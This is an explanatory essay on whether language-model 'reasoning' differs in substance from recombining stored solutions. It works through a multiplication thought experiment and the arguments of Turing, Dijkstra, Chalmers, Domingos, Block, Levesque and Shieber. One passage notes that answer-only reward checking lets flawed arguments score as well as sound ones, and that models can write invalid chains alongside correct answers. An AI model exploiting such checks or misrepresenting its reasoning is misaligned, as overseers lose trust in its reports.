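# Whether reasoning differs in substance from extensive synthesis over known solutions

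## What the disagreement is about

Large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, have become good at solving hard problems in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about how to describe what a model does when it solves one. Some say it reasons, while others say it selects relevant solutions from the enormous number it saw in training and combines them. Much of the argument is about whether these are two different processes or the same process described in different words.

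A small case makes the question easier to see. Somebody asks what 4,827 × 3,516 is, and three machines print the right answer, 16,971,732.

- The table has a ready answer for every pair of four-digit numbers. There are 9,000 such numbers, so it needs 81 million entries, and all it does is find the right row. Computer scientists call a store of this kind a lookup table.
- The adapter has a few million worked examples, and this question isn't among them. It finds a close one, 4,827 × 3,515 = 16,966,905, and adds another 4,827.
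- The multiplier has no long products in store, only the products of single digits and a rule for using them. It starts from the right: 7 × 6 is 42, so it writes 2 and carries 4. Next come 7 × 1 and 2 × 6, which make 19, or 23 with the carried 4, so it writes 3 and carries 2. After sixteen one-digit products it has all eight digits.

If each machine gets every four-digit question right, no test that uses only four-digit numbers and checks only the answers can tell them apart. A larger question, such as 48,271 × 3,516, can. The table has no row for it, and covering questions of that size would take another 810 million rows. The multiplier needs no new knowledge, only twenty one-digit products instead of sixteen.

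The adapter is hard to classify. If one factor in its nearest example is off by one, it needs only a single addition. But to get 48,271 × 3,516 from 48,271 × 3,000, it has to add 48,271 another 516 times, and a machine that can do that reliably is multiplying by repeated addition. So adapting old answers gradually becomes running a procedure. The multiplier is also a mixed case, since it looks up its one-digit products in a small table.

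### Function, algorithm and mechanism

The three machines share a function, which is the pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever process produces it. An algorithm is a finite procedure that computes a function step by step, like the multiplier's rule for writing and carrying. The machines differ in their mechanism, the process by which a given system actually gets from input to output.

The distinction has a history in the study of the mind. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 scheme to language models. Marr's "computational" level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The "algorithmic" level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution, and the "implementation" level concerns their physical form. Marr used a cash register as an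 example. Anyone can work out from arithmetic, without looking inside the register, that the total must not depend on the order in which items are rung up.

Marr's labels can mislead, because his "computational" level doesn't describe how the computing happens. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on consciousness in AI, calls its counterpart the behavioural level to avoid this confusion. It also gives examples of the physical forms one algorithm can take, such as Python code on a laptop, C++ on another machine, or a person sorting index cards by hand. "Mechanism", as used above, covers both of Marr's lower levels, which are the algorithm a system runs (if it runs one) and how the system physically runs it.

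Errors can reveal how a system works when its correct answers don't. Ku and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had to count the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Counting to 29 should be no harder than counting to 30, but people write "30" more often, so a system that relies on how often numbers appear in text would show this pattern. GPT-4 is long out of date and the figures needn't hold for its successors, but this kind of inference is still in use.

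### From question to answer in a language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. Developers train it by running it over a vast amount of text and adjusting billions of numerical weights to improve its predictions, without writing in rules of grammar or arithmetic. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position can draw on information from earlier positions. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one token, which the program adds to the text before running the stack again.

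A language model uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one, but the work a problem requires can grow. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a paper from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gives the example of addition. Adding a pair of two-digit numbers takes three one-digit additions, and adding a pair of four-digit numbers may take seven. A model can spread the work over many forward passes by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer, since everything it has written becomes part of its next input. In 2022, users prompted models to do this by showing them some worked solutions or just asking them to think step by step, and the answers got better.

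A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought unprompted. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how such models are usually trained. The model first learns to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own attempts and makes the kinds that score well more likely. The scores may come from a second model that has learned people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the steps or the final answer. If the software checks only the final answer, a bad argument that reaches the right answer scores as well as a good one.

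Researchers can sometimes find out whether a network is storing, adapting or calculating its answers. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on four-digit multiplication. A model that saw only questions and answers got fewer than 1% right, and a deeper network did no better. The first model learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in between, which depend on many products and carries at once. Another model was first trained with the intermediate sums written out. The researchers removed these a few at a time until only the question and answer remained, and this model got 100% right. They found that its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieved the ones it needed. This is recognisably calculation, though nobody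 had programmed the method and the finished model wrote no steps down.

Bai and colleagues only partly analysed their two-layer network, so their results are weak evidence of how a commercial model handles the same question. They add that some commercial models that give correct answers to multiplication questions may be passing the calculation to an outside tool. If so, a correct answer wouldn't show that the model itself had multiplied the numbers.

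### Definitions of reasoning

Which of the three machines reasons depends on the definition of reasoning, and there are many. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and concluded that it is not at all clear what researchers mean by the word. He found that one much-cited survey defines reasoning twice and then divides it into formal and informal kinds.

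Under many of the definitions, reasoning is a process in which a system reaches its conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. One example is Højer's summary of the dictionary sense as thinking about something logically and systematically.

The alternative is to judge a system by its results and say it reasons if it reaches sound conclusions on problems that are new to it. Laboratories tend to do this in practice. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers observe reasoning in language models mainly through behaviour, for instance by seeing whether a model adapts across domains or revises a conclusion when given new evidence. The requirement that the problems be new is important. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the example of addition: someone who can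 reason about it can do 23 + 37 and any other sum, and will quickly learn to add in another number base. Without that requirement, the standard is much easier to meet. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes human reasoning broadly as drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge, and on a generous reading even the table might qualify.

With the condition in place, the table fails both definitions. The multiplier passes both, at least for multiplication. So does a pocket calculator, which some people will take as a reason to require more of a definition. The adapter passes by result as far as its examples reach, but it is hard to classify by process. Adding another 4,827 follows from the laws of arithmetic, yet the adapter may do it only because neighbouring stored answers tend to differ by that much.

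A reasoning model can meet one standard and fail the other. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, separates evaluation by outcome from evaluation by process and points out that a model can go through flawed steps and still reach the right number. Kambhampati's laboratory trained a model only on correct chains of thought and found that it sometimes wrote an invalid chain together with a correct solution. Doing this once might be luck, but luck would be a poor explanation if a model did it on one new problem after another. Such a model would be reasoning according to the definition by result, but not according to the definition by process, applied to the text. Conversely, a person who carries out a long multiplication properly except for a slip on one carry has followed a good process to a wrong result.

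The definition by process also leaves open whether the process is the written chain of thought or the network's internal computation. A model could write nonsense while its internal computation is sound, or write a good proof through a computation that has little to do with the proof's reasoning.

The verdict can depend heavily on how reasoning is defined, as two of the works already named show. Kempt and Lavie, like Højer, accept a mathematical result that transformers with a chain of thought can solve problems that transformers without one cannot. They also agree that the models do not understand or think as people do. Kempt and Lavie conclude that imitating the process of thinking aloud, testing the paths it opens and trying again is a form of reasoning, though a brittle one. Højer concludes that the models perform inference, in the statistical sense of moving from data to a prediction,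 and that researchers should stop calling it reasoning.

### The dispute in 2026

Researchers and critics still disagree about why reasoning models succeed. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* collects opposing views, and nobody in it denies that the models produce significant and correct results. Even Kambhampati, the sharpest critic in the essay, said "We are in wondrous times" when asked about the proof an OpenAI model produced in May 2026, which settled the unit distance problem, a previously open question in geometry.

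Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would." An earlier study by Apple researchers had reported that reasoning models break down on simple tasks. Bubeck dismissed that finding as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. That may well be right, but it is a claim about his employer's products, and he also said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The critics conceded that findings about smaller and older models may not carry over to the newest ones.

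Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because developers keep the relevant evidence private. OpenAI has not published the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. OpenAI released a rewritten summary for the unit distance proof.

Some participants care less about the word "reasoning" than about whether a model can be relied on. Mitchell wants right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust a model when nobody can check its answer. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. The Quanta Magazine essay also cites advice the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave in 1976. A programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has begged the question, McDermott wrote, and would do better to name it "G0034"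 and see whether anyone can be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The same advice can be applied to the term "reasoning model". Without that label, one might make at least four claims about such a system.

- The question is only about words. Each side uses "reasoning" for something different, and once both describe what the model does without that word, they have nothing left to disagree about.
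- Mechanism decides what a system can do. A store of answers runs out where a procedure carries on, so the theory of computation, which studies what procedures can compute and at what cost, gives the two descriptions different consequences.
- Combining known solutions is a way of reasoning. Bottou (2011), in *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning*, proposed to define reasoning as "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question", and by that definition a model that assembles old solutions into a new one is reasoning.
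- Language models only retrieve approximately. This is Kambhampati's hypothesis, that a model produces text resembling the reasoning in its training data without running the procedure that the text depicts.

Some of these positions are compatible. Someone can think that combining solutions is reasoning and also that the way a model combines them limits which problems it can solve. Bottou's definition and Kambhampati's hypothesis are harder to reconcile, because the disagreement is partly about a question of fact, namely whether a model that prints 16,971,732 has carried out operations that would also have given the right product for other numbers.

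## The view that the question is only about words

The view that arguments of this kind are about vocabulary is much older than language models. Its first proponents were writing about whether machines think, but their argument applies to reasoning almost unchanged. If everyone agrees about what a machine prints, how long it takes and what its parts do, then whether to call the activity "reasoning" seems to be a question about what the word means.

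### Turing's replacement question

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it within a paragraph. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", it would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one he could state in fairly unambiguous words, rather than offering a better definition.

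Turing's new question is about a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who asks them questions, reads their typed answers and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. People can observe the result and agree on it, even if they disagree about thinking or about the game's value as a test.

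Later in the paper, Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and made two predictions. The first was that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The second, also quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, was that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. An essay in The New Atlantis interprets the second prediction as Turing's way of saying that computers can think. It may just be a prediction about English, which would fit his remark about the Gallup poll better, since usage can change without any change in the machines.

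Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so lose the game. He called this a strong objection, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play the game well. That answer is fair, but it makes the game informative only when the machine wins, and even a win doesn't show how the machine did it. Harnad (2008) says in *The Annotation Game* that this is part of Turing's real subject, which is whether machines can do what thinkers like us can do, "and if so, how". So Turing gives limited support to the view that the question is only about words. He thought the word "think" useless for an inquiry into machines, but he carried on with the inquiry.

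### Dijkstra's submarine

The best-known statement of the view comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He is usually quoted as calling the question of whether computers can think "no more interesting than the question of whether a submarine can swim", though the wording in his own papers is slightly different. The comparison goes back at least to 19 May 1983, when he wrote in *The fruits of misunderstanding* that he had declined that morning to write a popular article on whether machines can think. He had told the editor that he found the question "as ill-posed and uninteresting as the question 'Can submarines swim?'" In *The threats to computing science*, his keynote address to a conference in Austin in November 1984, he said that Turing's question was "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

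Readers disagree about what he meant. In November 2025 a Hacker News user called Symmetry posted the popular version, and the replies contain most of the possible readings. One is that English happens to use "fly" for airplanes but not "swim" for submarines, so the question is about English and not about how submarines move. Somebody recalled that Russian does use "swim" for submarines. Other participants took the remark as a protest against using human words for machines, or as a complaint about people overselling computers. In *Can Submarines Swim?*, Thakkar finds a category error in the question and uses the point against neuroscientists who say that the brain is a computer.

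In his writings, Dijkstra mostly supports the protest against human words. His 1983 remark stands in parentheses at the end of an attack on anthropomorphism, which he considered the worst of the misleading analogies in computing. He had seen people write that programs were "trying to do things" or "knowing things", and he warned readers that this was not harmless. He went further in *On anthropomorphism in science*, a talk to philosophers in September 1985. In his deliberately simplified history, the ancient Greeks explained that stones fall because they want to be at the centre of the earth, and that heavy stones are more eager to get there. After Galileo found that heavy stones fall no faster, Dijkstra said, the explanation could be kept by adding that heavy stones are also lazier.

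The joke has a serious point, which is that any result can be explained by saying the program wanted it, so such explanations predict nothing. Dijkstra also had a technical complaint that programmers who identify with a program tend to follow it through one possible run after another, and there are far too many runs to follow. He wanted them to treat the program's text as a formula and prove things about all its runs at once.

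This makes him hard to cite in support of the view that the choice of word doesn't matter. He thought the question of whether machines think was idle, but he also thought the vocabulary did damage, because it brings in human associations that nobody has checked. "Reasoning" has many such associations. Someone who hears that a model reasons will probably expect it to make the mistakes a person makes, and nobody would have expected GPT-4 to be so much better at counting thirty letters than twenty-nine.

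### Decisions about usage

The linguist Noam Chomsky states the view without qualification. In a passage that Quotewise, a collection of quotations, attributes to him, he compares asking whether a computer plays chess, does long division or translates Chinese with asking whether robots can murder or airplanes can fly. He adds that one could also ask whether people can fly, since the Olympic long-jump champion goes about a tenth as far as the champion chicken. He calls these "questions of decision, not fact". The decision is whether to extend a familiar word to a new case, and no discovery about airplanes could show that it was wrong.

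Chomsky thinks Turing agrees with him. A blog post, *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013), accuses him of misleading people by making Turing sound uninterested in thinking machines, when Turing plainly cared a great deal about them. The two positions are easy to reconcile, since Turing was impatient with the wording of the question because he was interested in the machines themselves.

One of Chomsky's examples, "doing long division", can mean either producing correct quotients or following the procedure children learn at school, working out the quotient digit by digit and subtracting along the way. Which sense to use is a decision about words. But once somebody has chosen the second, whether a given machine does long division is a question of fact, and an engineer could find out by opening the machine. Similarly, after somebody has decided how to use the word "reasoning", whether a machine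 reasons may still be a question of fact.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gives a practical version of the view. He told Quanta Magazine that his company wants models that solve problems that matter, and that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than about why they can do it. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, is a respectable precedent for judging a system by what it can do. Melanie Mitchell, who does care about the reasons, brought it up as a system that relies on statistical associations nobody understands and that seems to work.

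It is hard to hold this view consistently, though, and Bubeck himself doesn't. He told the same magazine that the model reasons as a human would, which is a claim about how it works, and he wouldn't need it if only results counted. The word "can" also raises a difficulty, because what a model can do includes problems that nobody has given it yet, and a list of solved problems records only what it has done. Predicting how it will do on new problems requires some assumption about how it gets its answers, even if only that it will go on as before. People who have to trust the method need a good prediction, though people who can easily check every answer may get by without one.

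### Barring the word "reason"

The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to find out whether a dispute is only about words. It calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. The standard example, from William James, is a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, behind it and to the other side. Once people agree on both of these facts, they have no further fact to settle about whether he goes round the squirrel.

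Chalmers's test is to bar the contested expression and have the parties try to state their disagreement without it. If they still disagree about a sentence that avoids the expression, and that disagreement was part of the original dispute, then the dispute wasn't wholly verbal. If they can't find such a sentence, it probably was. This isn't certain because a few concepts may be so basic that there are no other words for them. Chalmers thinks this could be true of consciousness and of what people ought to do.

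Højer's disagreement with Kempt and Lavie mostly disappears under this test, leaving only the question of whether to call what models do reasoning. They already agree about what a chain of thought adds and that models don't think as people do. Højer could also accept Kempt and Lavie's account of how a model tries out paths without changing his conclusion.

Bubeck and Subbarao Kambhampati would still disagree if neither used the word "reason". Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm" for the kind of problem they solve. If so, the models should fail in some cases where a model that had learned the algorithm would not. Bubeck's claim that newer models no longer break down on simple tasks can also be stated without the word.

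Some people deny that models reason because they think reasoning requires consciousness. For them, the test leaves a disagreement about consciousness, which may be real. But that is a separate subject, and it can't be used to predict whether a model will solve the next problem.

At least three questions about a model remain even without the word "reasoning", and the three multiplying machines show that each has a factual answer.

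Some differences between systems don't depend on which ones people call "reasoning", including what they can compute and how much storage and calculation they need. To multiply ten-digit numbers, a lookup table would need 81 quintillion entries, while a system that multiplies digit by digit would need a hundred one-digit products for each question.

Another difference is which inputs will fail. Suppose the adapter and the multiplier each get 95% of a test right. If the adapter's errors come from questions that are far from any stored example, its owner can guess in advance which answers to distrust and can improve it by adding examples in the gaps. If the multiplier's errors come from occasionally losing a carry, more examples won't help, and errors are most likely on the longest questions.

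Last, the machines differ in what happens when someone alters their internal parts. Suppose the entry for 7 × 6 in the multiplier's small table of one-digit products, with the 7 from the first number and the 6 from the second, is changed from 42 to 43. Every question with a 7 in the first number and a 6 in the second then comes out too high. There are 3,168 four-digit numbers that contain a 7 and as many that contain a 6, so this one change spoils 3,168 × 3,168 answers, or just over 10 million of the 81 million. Changing one entry in the big lookup table spoils exactly one answer. Changing one worked example in the adapter spoils the answers that start from it, an average of 27 if it has three million examples. So although the machines gave identical answers before the change, their errors afterwards show how each of them works.

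### A network as a sum over its training examples

The best technical argument that "reasoning" and "synthesis over known solutions" describe the same thing comes from a result by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), he showed how to rewrite a trained network's output as a weighted sum over its training examples.

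Gradient descent is the standard way of training a neural network. It repeatedly measures the network's error on the training examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. A kernel machine is an older, simpler learning system. It stores its training examples and answers a new question by measuring how similar the question is to each example and adding up the examples' contributions. This is close to what people mean when they say that a model just combines what it has seen.

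For a network that gives a single number as its output, the result is

$$y(x) \approx b(x) + \sum_{i} a_i(x)\, K(x, x_i)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the training examples. The term $b(x)$ is what the network would have answered before any training. $K(x, x_i)$ is the similarity between the question and example $i$, and $a_i(x)$ is the weight that the example gets in the sum. (This is a different use of "weight" from the network's own adjustable numbers.)

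The similarity isn't a comparison of how the two inputs look. At each moment of training, one can ask how the network's answer to $x$ would respond to a small change in each of its adjustable numbers, and ask the same about its answer to $x_i$. If the two answers respond to the same numbers in the same direction, a step that corrects one of them moves the other too. $K$ multiplies these responses together, adds them up over all the adjustable numbers, and adds up the result over the whole of training:

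$$K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot \nabla_w f_w(x_i)\, dt$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the network's answer when its adjustable numbers are $w$, and $\nabla_w$ stands for the list of responses. The weight $a_i(x)$ is an average, over training, of how strongly example $i$ was pushing its own answer up or down. The proof mostly consists of adding up changes. Each training step is a sum of pushes from the examples, and each push moves the answer to $x$ by an amount that depends on the overlap. The final answer is the initial answer plus all these movements.

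The formula is easier to follow for the smallest possible network, which has one adjustable number, $w$, and outputs $w$ times the input. Training on a single example, with input 1 and correct output 3, moves $w$ from 0 towards 3. Once $w$ reaches 3, an input of 5 gives 15.

In Domingos's terms, the network started with the answer 0, so $b$ is 0. The overlap between the input 5 and the example is 5 × 1 at every moment, so if training lasts ten units of time, the similarity is 50. The example pushes with a strength of 3 at first and hardly at all by the end, for an average of about 0.3. Multiplying 0.3 by 50 gives the answer, 15. For the input 1,000, the similarity is 10,000 and the answer is 3,000.

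So this network can be accurately described as comparing every question with the only example it has seen, or as multiplying by 3. It multiplies correctly even for inputs a thousand times larger than anything in its training, because the measure of similarity grows with the input. This supports the view that the question is about words, since the two descriptions seem to conflict but are both correct. It doesn't support the further claim that a system which combines examples must fail far from them. The small transformer that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply also learned by gradient descent. If the approximation holds for it, its answers are also a sum over training examples, and it still calculates them.

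The main objection to Domingos's result is that the weights depend on the question. An ordinary kernel machine learns one weight for each training example and uses the same weights for every question. In Domingos's formula, the average behind $a_i(x)$ counts most heavily the moments in training when the example and the question overlapped most, so a different question can give a different average. The network with one number avoids this because its overlaps never change during training, but a network with several layers generally does not. Domingos points out the dependence himself and says that the weights still play a similar role to those in an ordinary kernel machine.

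If the weights in Domingos's formula could depend on the question in any way, every function would fit the formula and it would be empty. To get the answer $g(x)$ from $m$ examples, one could set each example's weight to $g(x)$ divided by the product of $m$ and that example's similarity to the question, provided none of the similarities is zero. The course of training fixes Domingos's weights, but working them out afresh for each question requires the whole history of training. The term "kernel machine" suggests something much simpler, such as a store of examples with a fixed rule for consulting it.

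The theorem also doesn't fully describe a commercial language model. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely small training steps, while real training takes finite steps and usually adjusts them with a more elaborate rule. A language model gives a score to every possible next token, so each token of a chain of thought would need its own set of sums, with everything the model has written so far as part of the question. For a reasoning model, the examples would also have to include the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, and a sum over those is hard to describe as a combination of other people's solutions.

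### When two algorithms are the same

*When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2009) casts doubt on a remaining objection, that there is a fact about which algorithm a model runs and that this fact settles whether it reasons. People tend to think of an algorithm as more abstract than a program, so that many programs can express the same algorithm. If so, some relation of sameness would sort programs into groups, one for each algorithm. The three researchers argue that no such relation exists, because which programs people count as the same depends on what they want to know about them.

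It can be unclear whether two ways of doing long multiplication are the same algorithm. One works column by column and keeps only a running carry. Children usually learn the other, in which they write out a full row for each digit of the second number and add up the rows at the end. For a pair of four-digit numbers, both methods use the same sixteen one-digit products. A person who compares the multiplications will call them the same algorithm, but a person who compares how much has to be written down won't.

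A series of small changes makes it harder to say whether two algorithms are the same. Suppose a machine finds 4,827 × 3,516 by adding up 3,516 copies of 4,827. A programmer improves it by using round multiples, so that it adds 4,827,000 three times, 482,700 five times, 48,270 once and 4,827 six times. It now adds only fifteen numbers, which could easily pass for a tidier version of the same idea. The programmer then has it look up 7 × 6 instead of adding 7 six times, and do the same for the other digits. This also seems a minor change, but the machine now does long multiplication. If each version is the same algorithm as the one before, long multiplication is the same algorithm as adding a number to itself thousands of times. If they aren't all the same, somebody has to say which change made the difference, and people with different purposes will choose differently.

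This supports the view that the question is about words, because it means that whether the model runs the multiplication algorithm is partly a matter of decision. But how one groups the three versions doesn't change the fact that the first has to add 3,516 numbers and the second has to add fifteen.

### A criterion for a difference in description only

That suggests a way to tell a difference in wording from a difference in substance without first settling what reasoning is, or when two algorithms are the same. Two accounts of a system differ only in wording if they predict the same outputs, the same resource use and the same responses to intervention. The predicted outputs must match for every input the system could receive, including untried ones. Resources include time, memory and the number of tokens a model needs to write. An intervention is a deliberate change to the system's parts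 or intermediate steps.

People who use the criterion have to say how finely they are measuring. Multiplying by rows and multiplying by columns differ in substance if memory use is measured, but they are the same if only the number of one-digit products counts, at least until someone alters the intermediate steps. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich describe this dependence on one's purpose, which is harmless as long as both sides of an argument measure the same things.

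Domingos's result illustrates the criterion because it can be read in two ways. The first reading is that when the network receives a question, it compares the question with each of its training examples. If so, answers should take longer when there were more examples, and the network should stop working if someone deletes the training data. Both predictions are false. A network of a given size takes the same time per token however much text it was trained on, and it runs on a computer that holds none of that text. The second reading is that the finished network's behaviour is mathematically equal, or nearly equal, to a certain sum. This reading makes the same predictions as a description of the network's layers, as far as the approximation holds, so the two differ only in how they describe the network.

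The claims that a language model "reasons" and that it "synthesises known solutions" don't yet predict enough for anyone to apply the criterion. Suppose two people make these claims more specific. One says that the model adapts the nearest solutions it has seen, so it will fail if someone changes the rules of a familiar puzzle and the usual solution no longer works. The other says that it has learned a procedure that takes the rules as an input, so it will cope with the change, and altering the part of the network that represents a rule will alter the answer accordingly. These two people disagree about the model, and an experiment could show that one of them is wrong. If they wouldn't say which changes to the puzzle would make the model fail, what it would need to cope, or what would follow from altering its parts, they would be disagreeing only about words, like people arguing about whether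 submarines swim.

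## The view that mechanism decides what a system can do

Two machines can give the same answers to every question anybody has asked them and still need very different amounts of memory and time. According to this view, that difference determines which further questions each machine can answer. The case for the view grew out of a thought experiment in which a philosopher imagined a machine that nobody could build, to argue that good answers don't prove intelligence. Computer scientists replied that the interesting question was why the machine couldn't be built.

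### Block's conversation machine

Turing's imitation game tests a machine only by its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass with no intelligence, and used it to argue that no such test can be enough.

The machine's programmers start with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, which is a very large but finite set. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which the party giving the replies always makes sense. They might give the replies a consistent personality by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. Then they store these conversations in the machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that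 begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. It can continue for an hour, whatever the interrogator types.

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. That is hard to maintain for the machine Block describes, since its programmers can store any reply a person might give.

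Block knew that the machine was absurdly large. Starting from an old estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, he supposed that $10^{15}$ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences. That gives $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the size didn't matter because he was attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition.

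This reply is fair in an argument about a definition, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how a real machine works. Every real machine has limited memory, so if one gives good answers to more questions than it could have stored, it isn't Block's machine, and we can know this without looking inside it.

### Levesque's sum

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, answered the philosopher John Searle in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) by moving the argument from conversation to arithmetic, where nobody disputes which answers are right. In Searle's thought experiment, the Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese writes perfect Chinese replies by following a rule book. Searle claimed that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese if he memorized the book, and Levesque replied that this depends on the book.

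Levesque imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room. People pass in sheets of paper, each listing twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum. Levesque describes two books that would make this possible.

Book A is a table. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and the divisions continue to a depth of twenty. The person follows the numbers to the right place and copies out the sum printed there. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person isn't adding. But the book needs

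$$\left(10^{10}\right)^{20} = 10^{200}$$

entries. He allows the universe $10^{100}$ atoms, which is generous, since the usual estimate for the observable universe is nearer $10^{80}$. Even on his figure, every atom would have to hold $10^{100}$ entries.

Book B is pamphlet-sized. It has a hundred-entry table with the sums of all pairs of single digits, and a few instructions for using it. The person starts with the last digits of the twenty numbers and adds them one at a time to a running total. If the total is 93, the person writes down 3 and carries 9 to the next column. If the digits in that column add up to 101, the carried 9 makes 110, so the person writes 0 to the left of the 3 and carries 11. After ten columns, the whole sum is on the paper. Adding a digit to the running total takes three look-ups, so adding all twenty numbers takes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 look-ups.

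The gap widens as the questions get longer. If each sheet has a twenty-first number, Book A must be ten billion times larger, while a person using Book B does another thirty look-ups. If the twenty numbers instead have eleven digits each, Book A needs $10^{220}$ entries, while the person using Book B works through one more column of digits, which takes another sixty look-ups.

A smaller version of Book A would almost certainly fail on a random sheet. Levesque considers a table with only $10^{20}$ of the entries, which he thought was about the largest anyone could build in 2009. The chance that a random sheet is in it is one in $10^{180}$.

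Twenty ten-digit numbers can't add up to more than 199,999,999,980, so there are only about 200 billion possible sums, and a list of them would fit on an ordinary hard drive. But the list is useless without a way to tell which sum belongs to which sheet, and a table of those pairings would be too big to store. Similarly, any system that people describe as picking from known solutions may well have the right solution stored and still need a way of finding it that isn't itself a table.

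Levesque draws the stronger conclusion that nobody can produce these sums reliably without adding. He argues that when the answers can't all be looked up, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He would count a method as addition, however strange it looked, if it did this without outside help and worked, or could easily be adapted to work, for any list of numbers. He mentions a 1962 method of multiplication that is quite unlike the one taught in school and needs far fewer steps for long numbers, but is still plainly multiplication.

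The arithmetic rules out Book A but not every method between Book A and addition, and Levesque's last step is partly a decision about what to call "addition". That decision seems harmless for sums, where any method that is exactly right on all $10^{200}$ sheets can reasonably be called addition. It is less harmless for tasks where nobody can say exactly what the right answer is, or where being right most of the time is enough. A system that added only the leading digits of the numbers could get the first three digits of nearly every sum right, and it would appear able to add on a test that accepted rough answers.

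### How soon a stored conversation runs out

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, applies the same reasoning to Block's machine in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that the machine is conceivable and that a test of behaviour therefore can't prove intelligence by logic alone. He then asks how much weaker than logical proof the standard would have to be. His answer has two parts, one about sampling and the other about physics.

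The sampling part deals with questions that nobody asked. A machine that passes one test may have been lucky, but luck runs out quickly. Suppose that an examiner draws $k$ tests at random from all the possible ones and the machine passes at least three quarters of them. If the machine could in fact handle less than half of the possible tests, the chance of such a result would be below

$$e^{-k/16}$$

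which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred tests and less than 1 in $10^{27}$ for a thousand. So a modest number of tests is good evidence about an enormous number of untried ones.

The physical part limits how many of those the machine could have stored. Shieber assumes that nothing can hold a bit of information in a space smaller than about $10^{-35}$ metres across, the scale below which current physics no longer works. At that density the whole universe could hold at most $10^{184}$ bits, which he rounds up to $10^{200}$. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each additional character about doubles the number of plausible texts. A conversation of some 670 characters, or 140 words, takes less than a minute at an ordinary speaking rate, and there are already more possible conversations of that length than bits the universe could hold.

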